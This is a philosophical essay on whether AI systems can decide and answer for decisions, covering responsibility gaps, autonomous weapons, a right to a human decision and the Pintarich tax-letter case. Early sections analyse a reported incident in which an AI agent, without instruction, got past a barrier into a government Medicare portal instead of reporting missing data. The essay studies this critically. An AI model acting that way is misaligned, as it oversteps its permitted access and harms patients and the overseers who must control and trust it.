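- Being blamed: someone judges that a party did wrong without a good excuse. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and Kwon conceded that the company's response had not been good enough.
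- Being liable: the law can make a party pay or punish it. At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law.

Responsibility can mean causing an outcome, answering for it, being blamed for it or owing compensation for it, and any of these can occur without the others. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a young child who causes harm but whom nobody holds morally responsible. A surgeon whose patient dies may explain herself so well that nobody blames her. Under strict liability, a food company can owe compensation even if it was careful. Neither causing an outcome nor owing compensation is enough to make something a decider, since a hurricane can cause harm and an insurer can take over the duty to pay. The claim that a decider must be responsible is therefore most plausible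 if it means that a decider must be able to answer for the decision. Coeckelbergh takes a similar idea from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who holds that a defendant must be able to engage with reasons for action before a court can call her to account.

### Three conditions, a ferry company and an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for holding an agent morally responsible in their book *Group Agency* (2011). As Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes them, there are three:

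- Normative significance: the agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- Judgemental capacity: it has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options morally.
- Relevant control: it has the control it needs to choose between them.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines moral agency as the capacity to make moral judgements and respond to them, and treats access to information as a separate condition for responsibility. A dog is not a moral agent because it cannot judge right and wrong. People whose captors have kept the facts from them can make moral judgements, but they do not know enough to be fully responsible.

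Companies can meet these conditions. List discusses Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers had turned them down, so the company faced a morally significant choice. It could have judged that choice, because a company can set up a safety committee, listen to objections and act on them. It also had control, since it paid for the ships' equipment. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level, yet the courts did not seem to hold anyone adequately responsible. List thinks treating the company itself as responsible might have avoided this.

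The agent in the Medicare case also faced a morally significant choice. It could have reported that the figures were not public, but according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, it tried to get past a digital barrier without being told to. Dai thought AI systems did worst on the condition of relevant control. She pointed out that a language model that writes "action A is better than action B" has not carried out either action. This is a good objection to calling a chatbot responsible, but it does not apply to an agent that runs commands on a government's computer. Dai also argued that a model could answer at most for single outputs, not for harmful patterns across many of them, and that still seems right.

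It is harder to tell whether the agent had the capacity to judge. Many language models will say, when asked, that nobody should enter private files without permission. But moral agency requires responding to such judgements as well as making them, and this agent entered the portal. One lapse is weak evidence that it lacked the capacity, since burglars usually know that burglary is wrong. OpenAI could learn more by repeating the case, telling the agent that the portal is private or that entering it could harm patients, and seeing whether it stops.

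### Moral zombies

Some philosophers would not accept any result of such a test, because they think that grasping a moral reason requires feeling. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines one that gives to charity and insults people without ever feeling sympathy or guilt, and she regards algorithms as rough copies of such creatures. Her argument has three premises:

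1. To act for a moral reason, an agent must value something.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.

It follows that algorithms never act for moral reasons and are not moral agents. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that the woman's pain was the zombie's reason if the zombie has never felt pain. Similarly, she says a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping is following an instruction, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like.

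She also argues that instructions are only a substitute for moral reasons. A robot ordered never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and programmers could not list every exception in advance. This is a problem for rule-based programs, but less clearly for trained models. Her remark that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons is also out of date, since users now give language models arguments all the time and the models sometimes change what they do. Véliz could reply that an argument is only an input to the model, not a reason for it, but that reply depends on her premise that only feeling beings can value things.

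Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency does not require conscious experience. She says it requires four capacities: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding them. Understanding why something is wrong means being able to follow an explanation, give one in one's own words and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. None of this seems to require feeling anything. People also understand harms they have never experienced. A man can grasp why it matters that someone is a refugee without having been one, and most people think it wrong to torment an octopus even though they cannot imagine its pain.

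Véliz can accept these examples, since she says only that moral agents need some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, and everyone in Semler's examples has that. The examples show that no particular experience is necessary, but they leave open whether a being with no experience could understand harm. Semler admits that her case is partly speculative, because no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. But she reasonably asks why having had a toothache should determine whether someone understands harms like depression or exile, if it doesn't tell them what those harms are like.

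Véliz and Semler both discuss psychopaths, who can describe other people's feelings accurately but seem to share them very little. Véliz concludes that intelligence without moral emotion is not enough for moral agency. Semler replies that psychopaths may understand morality and not care to follow it, or may have other faults of reasoning that explain their conduct. The example therefore does not settle the matter. So far, Véliz has given a reason to doubt that present systems grasp what is wrong with harming someone, but she has not shown that no machine could.

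### Punishing something that does not mind

Véliz also objects that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because freedom means nothing to it. Dai doubts that any sanction could shape a model's future behaviour the way penalties shape people's. Developers can retrain it, but she thinks this only raises the question of how it ought to behave. These objections concern different purposes of punishment. Retraining can prevent a repetition, much as taking away a dangerous driver's licence does, but it cannot make the agent suffer for what it did, which retribution requires.

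Companies are in much the same position. A fine reduces a company's assets, but the company does not feel the loss. Anyone who thinks that only beings that can suffer can be responsible must say that the ferry company was not responsible, and that only its managers and staff could be. Some philosophers accept this. Others will reply that a fine matters to the people inside the company, who can change its conduct, whereas no people make up an AI agent. But even if this means that companies can be punished and AI agents cannot, it does not show that agents cannot answer for their decisions. A diplomat with immunity from prosecution can still explain why she parked across an ambulance bay, and she owes the people she blocked an explanation.

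### Moral agents that are not responsible

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid most of these disputes by separating moral agency from responsibility. On their view, something is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus and can alter the rules by which it changes. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which someone describes it. A moral threshold sets a limit on the agent's observable behaviour. The agent is good if all its actions stay within that limit and evil if any of them does not. A moral agent needs no free will, feelings or mental states, so animals and organisations can be moral agents too.

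As Véliz quotes them, Floridi and Sanders call an agent "accountable" for good or evil if it is the source of it, and "responsible" only if it also has the right intentional states. In this sense, the Medicare agent was accountable for the breach, and OpenAI could stop or modify it without asking whether it was to blame. That is a sensible way to deal with a dangerous system. Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent already means that people may properly praise or blame it, which is partly a dispute about words. The main difficulty for the question of who decides is that being accountable in this sense is close to causing, as described above. An agent could be accountable and still be unable to give the Australian government any reason for what it did.

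The parallel with corporations goes further, because a company can reply when challenged. List argues that organisations are agents distinct from their members and that some of them can engage with moral reasons. If agency does not need a human body, he sees no barrier in principle to an AI system doing the same, though he does not think the systems that existed in 2021 did so. A critic may answer that companies can discuss reasons only because they consist of people who can. For example, OpenAI could explain itself in Sydney because Kwon could. List replies that using people is just one way to build an organisation that responds to reasons, and that an AI system would need another. That is possible, but then the success of companies is not evidence that a system can respond to reasons without people.

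List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or a legal representative takes it on in full. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, thinks that requiring moral machines is too onerous and that transferring responsibility to a representative is less novel than it looks. He argues that the transfer could fill a gap only by applying norms of group responsibility that already have their own justification. The Medicare hearing gives him some support, because Parliament did not need a special theory of AI to call on the company that had trained the model.

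### How a responsibility gap could open

Companies do not always have such an obvious failing to apologise for. In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody was responsible. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee its behaviour and control it.
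2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer or the operator can do this. If a lift fails although its owner followed the manual, people look to the manufacturer.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour in use, in ways that neither of them can predict even in principle.
4. So neither is responsible for harm that results from what it has learnt.
5. The machine is not responsible either.
6. So sometimes nobody is.

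Matthias did not think that society could realistically give up such machines, so he expected it to face the gap.

Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, and asked who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army of this risk, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less they determine its choices. The commanding officer sent it out but did not control whom it attacked. The aircraft itself cannot be punished in any way that matters to it. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths, so he argued that armies should not use such weapons.

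On Johannes Himmelreich's definition, which List adapts, a responsibility gap arises when something with only a minimal form of agency does an action, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal person who had done the same would have been. An earthquake leaves no such gap because no agent caused it, and few people feel that blame is missing. Difficulty in tracing blame doesn't create a gap either. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes cases where several people made mistakes, and investigators struggle to sort out who did what, from cases where there is nobody to hold to account.

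### Closing the gap or living with it

Matthias concludes too quickly that people are not responsible for what they could not predict. A zookeeper who leaves the tiger's cage open cannot predict which visitor it will attack, but he is still to blame if he knows that leaving the cage open is dangerous. List also denies that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators, though he thinks gaps in responsibility remain possible when everyone involved has been careful.

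In "Responsibility for Killer Robots" (2019), Himmelreich argued similarly that a commander who can send out an autonomous weapon or keep it back has some control over whether it does harm, even if she does not select the targets. Sparrow's argument assumes that she has none. Daniel Tigard went further in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021). He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can accommodate new technologies, so people do not have to choose between banning the machines and accepting harm that no one answers for.

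Some writers think people can take on responsibility that would not otherwise be theirs. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) proposed that commanders accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do. It is hard to see how this could work for blame, since a woman who offers to take the blame for her brother's theft does not become a thief. Maximilian Kiener (2022) rejects the proposal and suggests that people can instead make themselves answerable, even after the harm has happened. His suggestion is much more plausible, because someone can promise to explain, apologise and put things right without claiming to have done the deed.

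The Medicare breach does not seem to have left much of a gap in responsibility. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the inquiry the agent's access "should not have happened" and that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time and sounds an alarm when a model misuses the internet. This had allowed the company to tell New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. If OpenAI could have taken these precautions before June, it can be blamed in the ordinary way for not doing so, whatever one thinks of the agent. It is to blame for the delay in any case, because people chose when and where to send the e-mail.

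Suppose instead that a company had taken every reasonable precaution and its agent still did serious damage. Strict liability would secure compensation, but nobody would be to blame. John Danaher argues in "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022) that people should sometimes welcome this absence of blame. In some choices, every option leaves a moral obligation unmet, as when two patients need the only ventilator. Doctors who make such choices may deceive themselves about what they have done or feel guilty for years. Letting a machine choose could spare them this, but only if nobody then looks for someone to blame.

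Danaher's argument covers choices in which every option wrongs someone, so it does not justify careless deployment. The Medicare agent did not face such a choice, because it could have reported that it had not found the figures. Even in the ventilator case, someone can answer for the decision if nobody is to blame, and that makes the lack of blame easier to accept. The hospital can still owe the family of the patient who died an explanation of why it used the machine and what the machine's decision was based on.

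### Deciding without answering, and answering without deciding

Even if no machine can answer for what it does, it may not follow that machines don't decide. A four-year-old choosing between the swings and the slide thinks about it and picks the slide. Most people would say she decided, although nobody would hold her fully responsible if she chose to push another child off it. A man with a delusion may decide to leave home because he believes that spies are watching the house. His illness excuses him, but he still acted deliberately. Sparrow himself compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently of their commanders without being fully responsible for what they do.

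A defender can say that these people decide only in part, because deciding fully includes, by definition, being able to answer. But if the definition is the only support, "it cannot answer, so it did not decide" is a claim about how someone uses a word, not about machines. The defender needs a link between deciding and being able to answer that doesn't depend on the definition. The best candidate is that deciding means treating some considerations as reasons, and whoever does that can usually say what they were. On this view, a being that could never give or recognise a reason would not be deciding, whatever it selected.

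The link between deciding and being able to answer for the decision is plausible, but answerability comes in degrees. A four-year-old can explain that she chose the slide because it is faster, and at ten she can consider whether her choice was fair to the others in the queue. A language-model agent can also give a reason for getting round a barrier. That reason may not be what caused the action, but people are often wrong about their motives too. An agent can give such a reason without being an appropriate target of punishment or even blame. The link therefore gives some support to the view that deciders must be able to engage with reasons, but much less to the view that they must bear full moral responsibility.

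People also answer for decisions that others made. Kwon told the inquiry that people at OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He did not present the e-mail as his own choice, but he answered for it. Alrawashdeh describes a nurse who follows a hospital's guidelines and places a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, where she has a heart attack. If the guidelines were at fault, the people who wrote them should answer for it, though the nurse decided where to put her. Answering for a decision is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having made it, and a person's office can require them to answer for a choice they had no part in.

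### Somebody must answer

The need for answers does support a rule that somebody must answer for every decision that seriously affects people, which is weaker than a rule that a human must make each of those decisions. A bank could let its agent approve and refuse loans, as long as someone at the bank had to justify each refusal on request. A person or an organisation could fill this role today and, if Semler is right, a machine might one day.

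The rule still requires a good deal. People must hear about something before they can demand reasons for it. In the Medicare case, twelve weeks passed between the access and the e-mail, and Kwon agreed that the breach might not have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. Australia was considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Investigators also need to know what happened inside the system, and List mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka to fit machines with an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder.

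Whoever answers for a decision also needs their own reasons for having relied on the machine. Babushkina argues that responsibility for a decision differs from responsibility for the action that follows, and describes someone relying on an AI system's estimate that an animal is a dog when choosing whether to take it home. The system has a high reported success rate, but it recognises wolves by the snow in the background of the picture. If the animal turns out to be a wolf, the system's estimate explains the mistake but doesn't justify it. The person would have to say why they trusted the estimate and whether they had asked what it was based on.

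Likewise, a bank that refuses the applicant who missed payments while in hospital must either justify counting those missed payments against her or reconsider. The rule does not require the bank to stop using a machine to score applicants.

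## Is a person wronged when a machine decides about them?

A parole board uses a program that predicts reoffending more accurately than any board member, and the program turns a prisoner down. An official can explain the result, correct mistakes in the prisoner's file and justify relying on the program, so somebody answers for the refusal. Even if the prisoner accepts that a careful board would have refused him too, he can still object that nobody thought about him.

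The philosopher Christine Susienka defends objections of this kind in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, arguing that handing high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade human dignity even if human experts would agree with every result. If she is right, removing bias and error from the software would not answer the objection. She focuses on cases where the decider already has duties to the person, as judges do to defendants, doctors to patients, and citizens to one another.

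### What the person loses

Susienka borrows an idea from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who distinguished two kinds of respect in 1977. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's merits, such as a violinist's skill. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, and everybody has a claim to it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a claim to recognition respect.
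2. When someone in a position of authority makes a decision that could change a person's life, recognition respect requires a moral agent to "bear the moral weight" of it. This means endorsing the decision for this particular person, knowing what it will do to their life.
3. An AI system cannot do this, because it lacks self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share.
4. So leaving the decision to an AI system denies the person respect, even if the decision is correct.

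Susienka thinks a judge who reads out a program's sentence without making it her own is only reporting it. Whether step 3 holds for every possible machine depends partly on whether moral understanding requires feeling, which Véliz and Semler disagree about. Susienka adds that even a machine able to bear the weight would lack the obligations people have to one another.

Step 2 is open to counterexamples. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that a uniform rule can be morally compelling, and a general military draft is an example. A draft may send a man to his death because of his year of birth, without anyone having considered him individually. Susienka could reply that the state makes no claim about a man when it drafts him, whereas when it refuses him parole it claims that he is too dangerous to release. That distinction seems fair, but it implies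 that people are not always entitled to individual consideration, even when their lives are at stake.

### What the deciders lose

The other half of Susienka's argument concerns the people who hand decisions over. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey's idea that democracies start to break down when citizens lose a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. She also quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society every statement of what the law requires is also a question about whether to follow it. A judge who has to pass the same harsh sentence for the tenth time may begin to doubt the law, but if a program passes the sentences, nobody has to face that doubt in court.

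This is a prediction about how people will change, and Susienka supports it by analogy to Dewey's account of political exclusion rather than with measurements. It also doesn't show that any particular defendant has been wronged. If judges need practice to keep their consciences alert, a court could reserve enough cases for them to decide, and no defendant could insist that his case be one of them.

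### Killing for the right reasons

The recognition argument is most persuasive in war, where the person targeted has no later chance to appeal. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered whether it is justified in the circumstances, and that an army therefore may not delegate that judgement to an automated process. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, warned the Human Rights Council that autonomous weapons would remove a moment of deliberation in which a person might hold back. He also thought that machines should not have power over life and death because they lack morality and mortality.

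Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that a weapon following written rules will make moral mistakes. Like Véliz's point about instructions, this is less clearly a problem for trained systems. The second would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. A good soldier attacks an enemy because the enemy is a combatant who threatens others. To act for that reason, the soldier has to see the threat as counting in favour of the attack, and Purves and colleagues think no AI system can have such an attitude. A weapon might therefore attack the same people a good soldier would, but not for the right reasons.

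To show that reasons matter, they imagine a racist who joins a just war because the enemy soldiers belong to an ethnic group he hates. He obeys the laws of war and kills only lawful targets, yet most people find his conduct disturbing. The example doesn't quite fit a machine, because the racist has a bad reason for killing and the weapon has none. His hatred insults his victims in a way that a sensor reading does not. Their example of a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral reasons is a closer match. But people may be uneasy about him because they fear what he will do next, and that fear would not apply to a weapon that had proved reliable.

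Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that armies already kill people whom nobody has considered individually. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it, and a landmine explodes under whoever steps on it. Purves and colleagues answer that a mine with sensors that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose its victims without the right reasons, while an ordinary mine does not choose at all. They accept that this objection applies only to the mine with sensors, though they say that sparing civilians would count in its favour.

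Sparing a child doesn't seem to make a mine worse in any respect. A more natural view is that the person who lays either mine decides to kill, and that only her knowledge of who will die varies. On that view, a gunner who shells a village without looking gives his victims less consideration than a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a column of tanks. Careless killing with any weapon then fails the demand for consideration, and an autonomous weapon is objectionable to the extent that the people who send it don't know whom it will attack.

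Another reply is that human soldiers also kill from hatred, fear or boredom. Purves and colleagues concede that sociopaths get into armies, but they distinguish tolerating a few from deploying large numbers of them as a policy. The distinction is sensible, but an army choosing how to carry out an attack still has to compare the weapon with the soldiers it actually has.

The hardest reply to answer is that machines might wrongly kill fewer people. If soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians in an operation and autonomous weapons would kill four, anyone who insists on using soldiers has to accept six more deaths so that a human being will have considered each killing. Purves and colleagues claim only that there is a strong reason against letting machines make life-or-death decisions. They accept that other reasons can outweigh it, and that fewer moral or practical mistakes might do so. Someone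 who wants an absolute ban could deny that the weapons would make fewer mistakes, or argue that they would make war more frequent. Huq, who is generally sceptical of arguments for human decisions, takes the second point seriously. He thinks one might plausibly speak of an obligation to keep a person involved if this prevented a rapid growth in drone strikes without seriously harming the war effort.

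### Parole, hiring and benefits

In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) expect people to hand over to machines many morally important decisions outside war, including how to distribute benefits and burdens. The recognition argument applies more strongly to some of these decisions than to others.

Parole is a strong case because the board controls someone's liberty and already has duties to him. Susienka says that a person in this position deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". She also says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, which is too strong. If 80 of every 100 prisoners with a similar record reoffend within a year, the board has a reason to worry about this one. Board members also generalise from prisoners they have met before, and they usually do it less carefully.

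Huq gives a better account of when statistics fall short. Suppose a laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walking past believes it because the screen looks blue to her. If the screen was not blue, the owner's mistake needs no further explanation, but the friend's does, and perhaps her eyesight is poor. Her belief depended on what the screen was showing, whereas the owner would have believed the same thing whatever it showed. Huq concludes that statistics can support predictions but are a poor basis for penalties meant to deter. A penalty based only on what similar people do would fall on someone whether or not he had done anything wrong, so it would give him no reason to behave.

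By this standard, a program may forecast whether a prisoner will reoffend, but it should not find him guilty of hitting a guard just because prisoners like him often do. A parole board may also have to decide questions that can't be settled by a forecast, such as whether he has served long enough.

Hiring is a weaker case because an applicant and a company are usually strangers, so the company does not have the kind of existing duty that Susienka relies on. If a program selects an employee of twenty years for dismissal, she has a much better claim that somebody should think about her before she is dismissed.

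AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool analyses the hearing transcript and other evidence and recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee then signs or revises the ruling, but five minutes may not be enough to consider the claimant's situation. On the other hand, if every ruling takes three hours, other people wait longer for money they need. Susienka allows that AI may sometimes be the best option, though she would still count the lack of recognition as a loss.

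### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and she lists Huq among those who advocate such a right. But Huq's article argues against a general right. He considers decisions in which the state imposes benefits or burdens on individuals, and he finds no ground that supports one.

Huq first argues that machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks either could do. He cites a study estimating that forecasts could cut the share of people who reoffend after being released following arraignment for domestic violence from 20% to 10%. He considers it a serious problem when a program's mistakes fall unfairly on one group, but says human deciders have the same problem.

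Huq distrusts the word "dignity" unless a fuller theory defines it. The argument from dignity assumes that a human decider shows more respect than a machine. But in a busy welfare office or criminal court, he points out, a powerful stranger may rank people in minutes, air their faults in front of others and dislike them. He thinks an impersonal decision might often be less humiliating, and mentions a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged.

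The best example in favor of a right to human review is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She got the error corrected only because one conscientious person looked into it, which seems to support giving everyone the right to demand a review by a person. Huq replies that people whom the program has rightly refused will appeal too, and that human reviewers will sometimes believe them.

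Suppose the program refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and a reviewer judges each appeal correctly 90% of the time. If all 1,000 appeal, the reviewer corrects 45 of the 50 wrongful refusals but also overturns 95 of the 950 correct ones, so review doubles the number of errors from 50 to 100. If only 200 people appeal, including all 50 who were wrongly refused, the reviewer leaves 5 errors uncorrected and makes 15 new ones, so the total falls to 20.

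Whether review helps therefore depends heavily on who appeals. Huq expects wealth, education and social class to predict who appeals better than the merits of the case do. He also cites evidence that human discretion can make results worse. After the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences increased sharply and in some places almost doubled. In studies of probation, officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate overall. But a simple count of errors treats every error as equally bad, and the public might reasonably prefer to pay two people who do not qualify rather than leave one family homeless.

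Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. It would require the state to use sound data, meet common industry standards and satisfy due process, privacy and equality requirements. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* agrees with him that the quality of a decision matters, not whether a human or a machine makes it. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also concludes that the right has failed to ensure accuracy or protect dignity, but he wants the law to find other ways to foster human agency.

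In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to arguments that justify machine decisions by pointing to the flaws of human ones. They say these arguments overlook the special emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. Susienka's account of recognition also provides an answer to Huq on dignity. He discusses how a decision feels to the person who receives it, while she is concerned with what the decider owes that person, however the decision feels. A judge who sneers at a defendant also fails to recognise him, so her argument calls for a considerate human decision, not just a human one. This makes her argument more plausible as ethics but less useful as law, because a court can order a person to decide a case but can't make that person care about it.

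Huq is less convincing on mercy. He says that a hope for mercy cannot support a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. The premise is true, but a prisoner might still have a right to put his case to someone capable of showing mercy.

The two sides are closer in practice than they first appear. Huq accepts that machines are unsuitable, now and for the foreseeable future, for decisions with ethical or normative components, which include many questions in civil and criminal trials. His reason is that machines cannot make these decisions well, so better technology could remove the limit. Susienka's limit would remain, because she thinks people owe certain decisions to one another even if a machine would reach the same result.

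### What people say about machine decisions

Public opinion affects whether a right to a human decision will exist, although it cannot settle whether machine decisions wrong people. Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the things that have justified new human rights in the past.

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five workshops held in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each group spent three hours learning about AI and discussing two of four imaginary uses: diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and identifying suspects. For each use, participants compared three systems, of which the more accurate typically gave less explanation or less chance to appeal.

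Many participants wanted a "human touch", but few of their reasons had to do with dignity alone. They often thought a machine would miss something important, such as whether an applicant would fit into a team. Some also wanted to be able to ask for an exception, which Woodruff and colleagues call "negotiability". A participant who worked in social housing was happy for a chatbot to tell tenants how to pay their rent, but thought a tenant who couldn't pay should always deal with a person. Others liked that human deciders are inconsistent, because a second phone call might get a better answer. One preferred a system that was right only 75% of the time in a police investigation, because people would trust it less. When the decision concerned a stroke, participants often put accuracy and speed first. The sample was small and the situations were imaginary, so the workshops show the range of reasons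 people give, but not how common each is.

Experiments give a better idea of why people prefer human decision-makers. In a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, people rated a manager's and an algorithm's decisions as equally fair when assigning and scheduling work, but thought the algorithm's were less fair when hiring and evaluating staff. In nine studies published the same year, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the outcome was good. This fits the recognition argument, since a preference based only on results should disappear when the results are good.

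"Having Your Day in Robot Court" (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, offers contrary evidence. Participants thought the same proceedings were fairer before a human judge than before an AI judge, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that was easier to understand. The remaining preference for human judges seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on whether the judge understood the litigant's perspective. If so, many people might accept an AI judge they believed was careful and accurate.

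All these researchers collected their data before chatbots came into everyday use. A 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Matan Rubin and colleagues suggests that familiarity has not removed the preference, at least for emotional support. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described an emotional situation and received a reply written by AI. They rated the reply as more empathic and supportive when the researchers said it came from a human. The participants wanted comfort rather than a decision, but the result suggests that people partly value having somebody attend to them, which better wording cannot provide.

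Some people would still choose the machine. Susienka mentions those who have experienced biased treatment in a country where officials apply the law unequally, and she would not prevent them from having an AI judge. This fits the half of her argument about the person judged, because people can usually give up what others owe them. It fits less well with the other half, because if judges and citizens lose their sense of responsibility by handing decisions over, a defendant's consent would not prevent that loss.

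## Does a legal decision need a human mind behind it?

A defendant who prefers an AI judge can have one only if the law treats the program's output as a judgment. Official acts usually involve some human thought, so courts seldom have to ask whether an act without any counts as a decision. In 2018 an Australian court had to answer that question about a letter from the tax office.

### The letter nobody read

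In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told Joseph Pintarich that he owed about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to remit (cancel) the interest, and the request went to an officer named Ian Celantano. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) describes a phone call that left Pintarich and Celantano with different ideas of what they had agreed. Celantano noted that Pintarich was to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". He asked Celantano to put the agreement in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

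Celantano typed some details into a template, and a computer system produced and sent a letter that he did not read. According to the letter, the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included interest. This was about $17,000 more than the tax alone and about $318,000 less than the whole debt. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter to lend him the money, and he paid on the last day allowed.

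In February Celantano told the accountant that the office was still considering the interest. In May 2015 the office refused to cancel most of it and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. After another year and many letters, it cancelled part of the interest, partly because its own letter had led Pintarich to borrow. He went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power to remit in December 2014 and could not use it again to grant him a smaller reduction.

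### A conclusion and its expression

Pintarich lost his appeal by two judges to one. All three thought the letter, on its natural reading, offered to settle the whole debt for the lump sum. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to remit interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but Celantano had reached no conclusion on the request because he wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel more than $75,000.

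The majority in *Pintarich* took its two elements of a decision from an earlier case about a refugee tribunal. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to staff, and later that day the applicant's adviser sent in new arguments. The judge had to decide whether it was too late for the member to reconsider. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind, so the answer depended on the outward act. The majority in *Pintarich* saw no reason not to apply the same general description to tax interest.

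Justice Kerr accepted that people usually decide in this way, but he thought the description might soon be "an artefact of the past", because government departments already relied on automated systems for decisions in bulk. He preferred to ask whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest and was responsible for the request, and nothing in the letter warned Pintarich of a mistake. Kerr compared Celantano to an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. His test would still exclude a tax demand from a dog catcher, who plainly has no power to tax anyone.

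Kerr's approach is close to Bergstra's idea that a decision is a recorded outcome that others act on because of the issuer's role, although Bergstra also requires explicit intentions. Kerr's approach deals with mistakes better than the majority's does. A court order that fails to express what the judge meant is still an order, and the law has procedures for correcting it. The tax office could have argued that it had made an invalid decision in December 2014, and the judges would have had to consider whether the error was bad enough to undo the decision. Instead, it avoided that examination by arguing that it had made no decision at all.

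The majority's result also has some merit. The statute allows the tax office to cancel this kind of interest only if it is "satisfied" of certain things, such as that special circumstances make it fair, and nobody at the office had been satisfied of any of them. On Kerr's view, the public would have lost over $300,000 because of a stray sentence in a template.

### What the case does and doesn't establish

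The legal scholar Anna Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, accurately summarises the ruling as finding no decision because the automated letter lacked the necessary mental process of an authorised officer. The court did not hold that computers cannot make legal decisions. No computer had assessed Pintarich's request. The system filled in a form letter, and a person was involved from beginning to end. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have until 30 January to pay, but had not reached a conclusion on the interest. A typist who left the wrong paragraph in a letter could have caused the same dispute without a computer.

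The majority also accepted that its test may not suit every issue. It discussed an earlier case in which two organisations had applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. By granting one application, the council refused the other, even if no one had thought about refusing it. The majority thought the polo case was different because it concerned which decisions a tribunal could review, and saw no conflict with its own approach.

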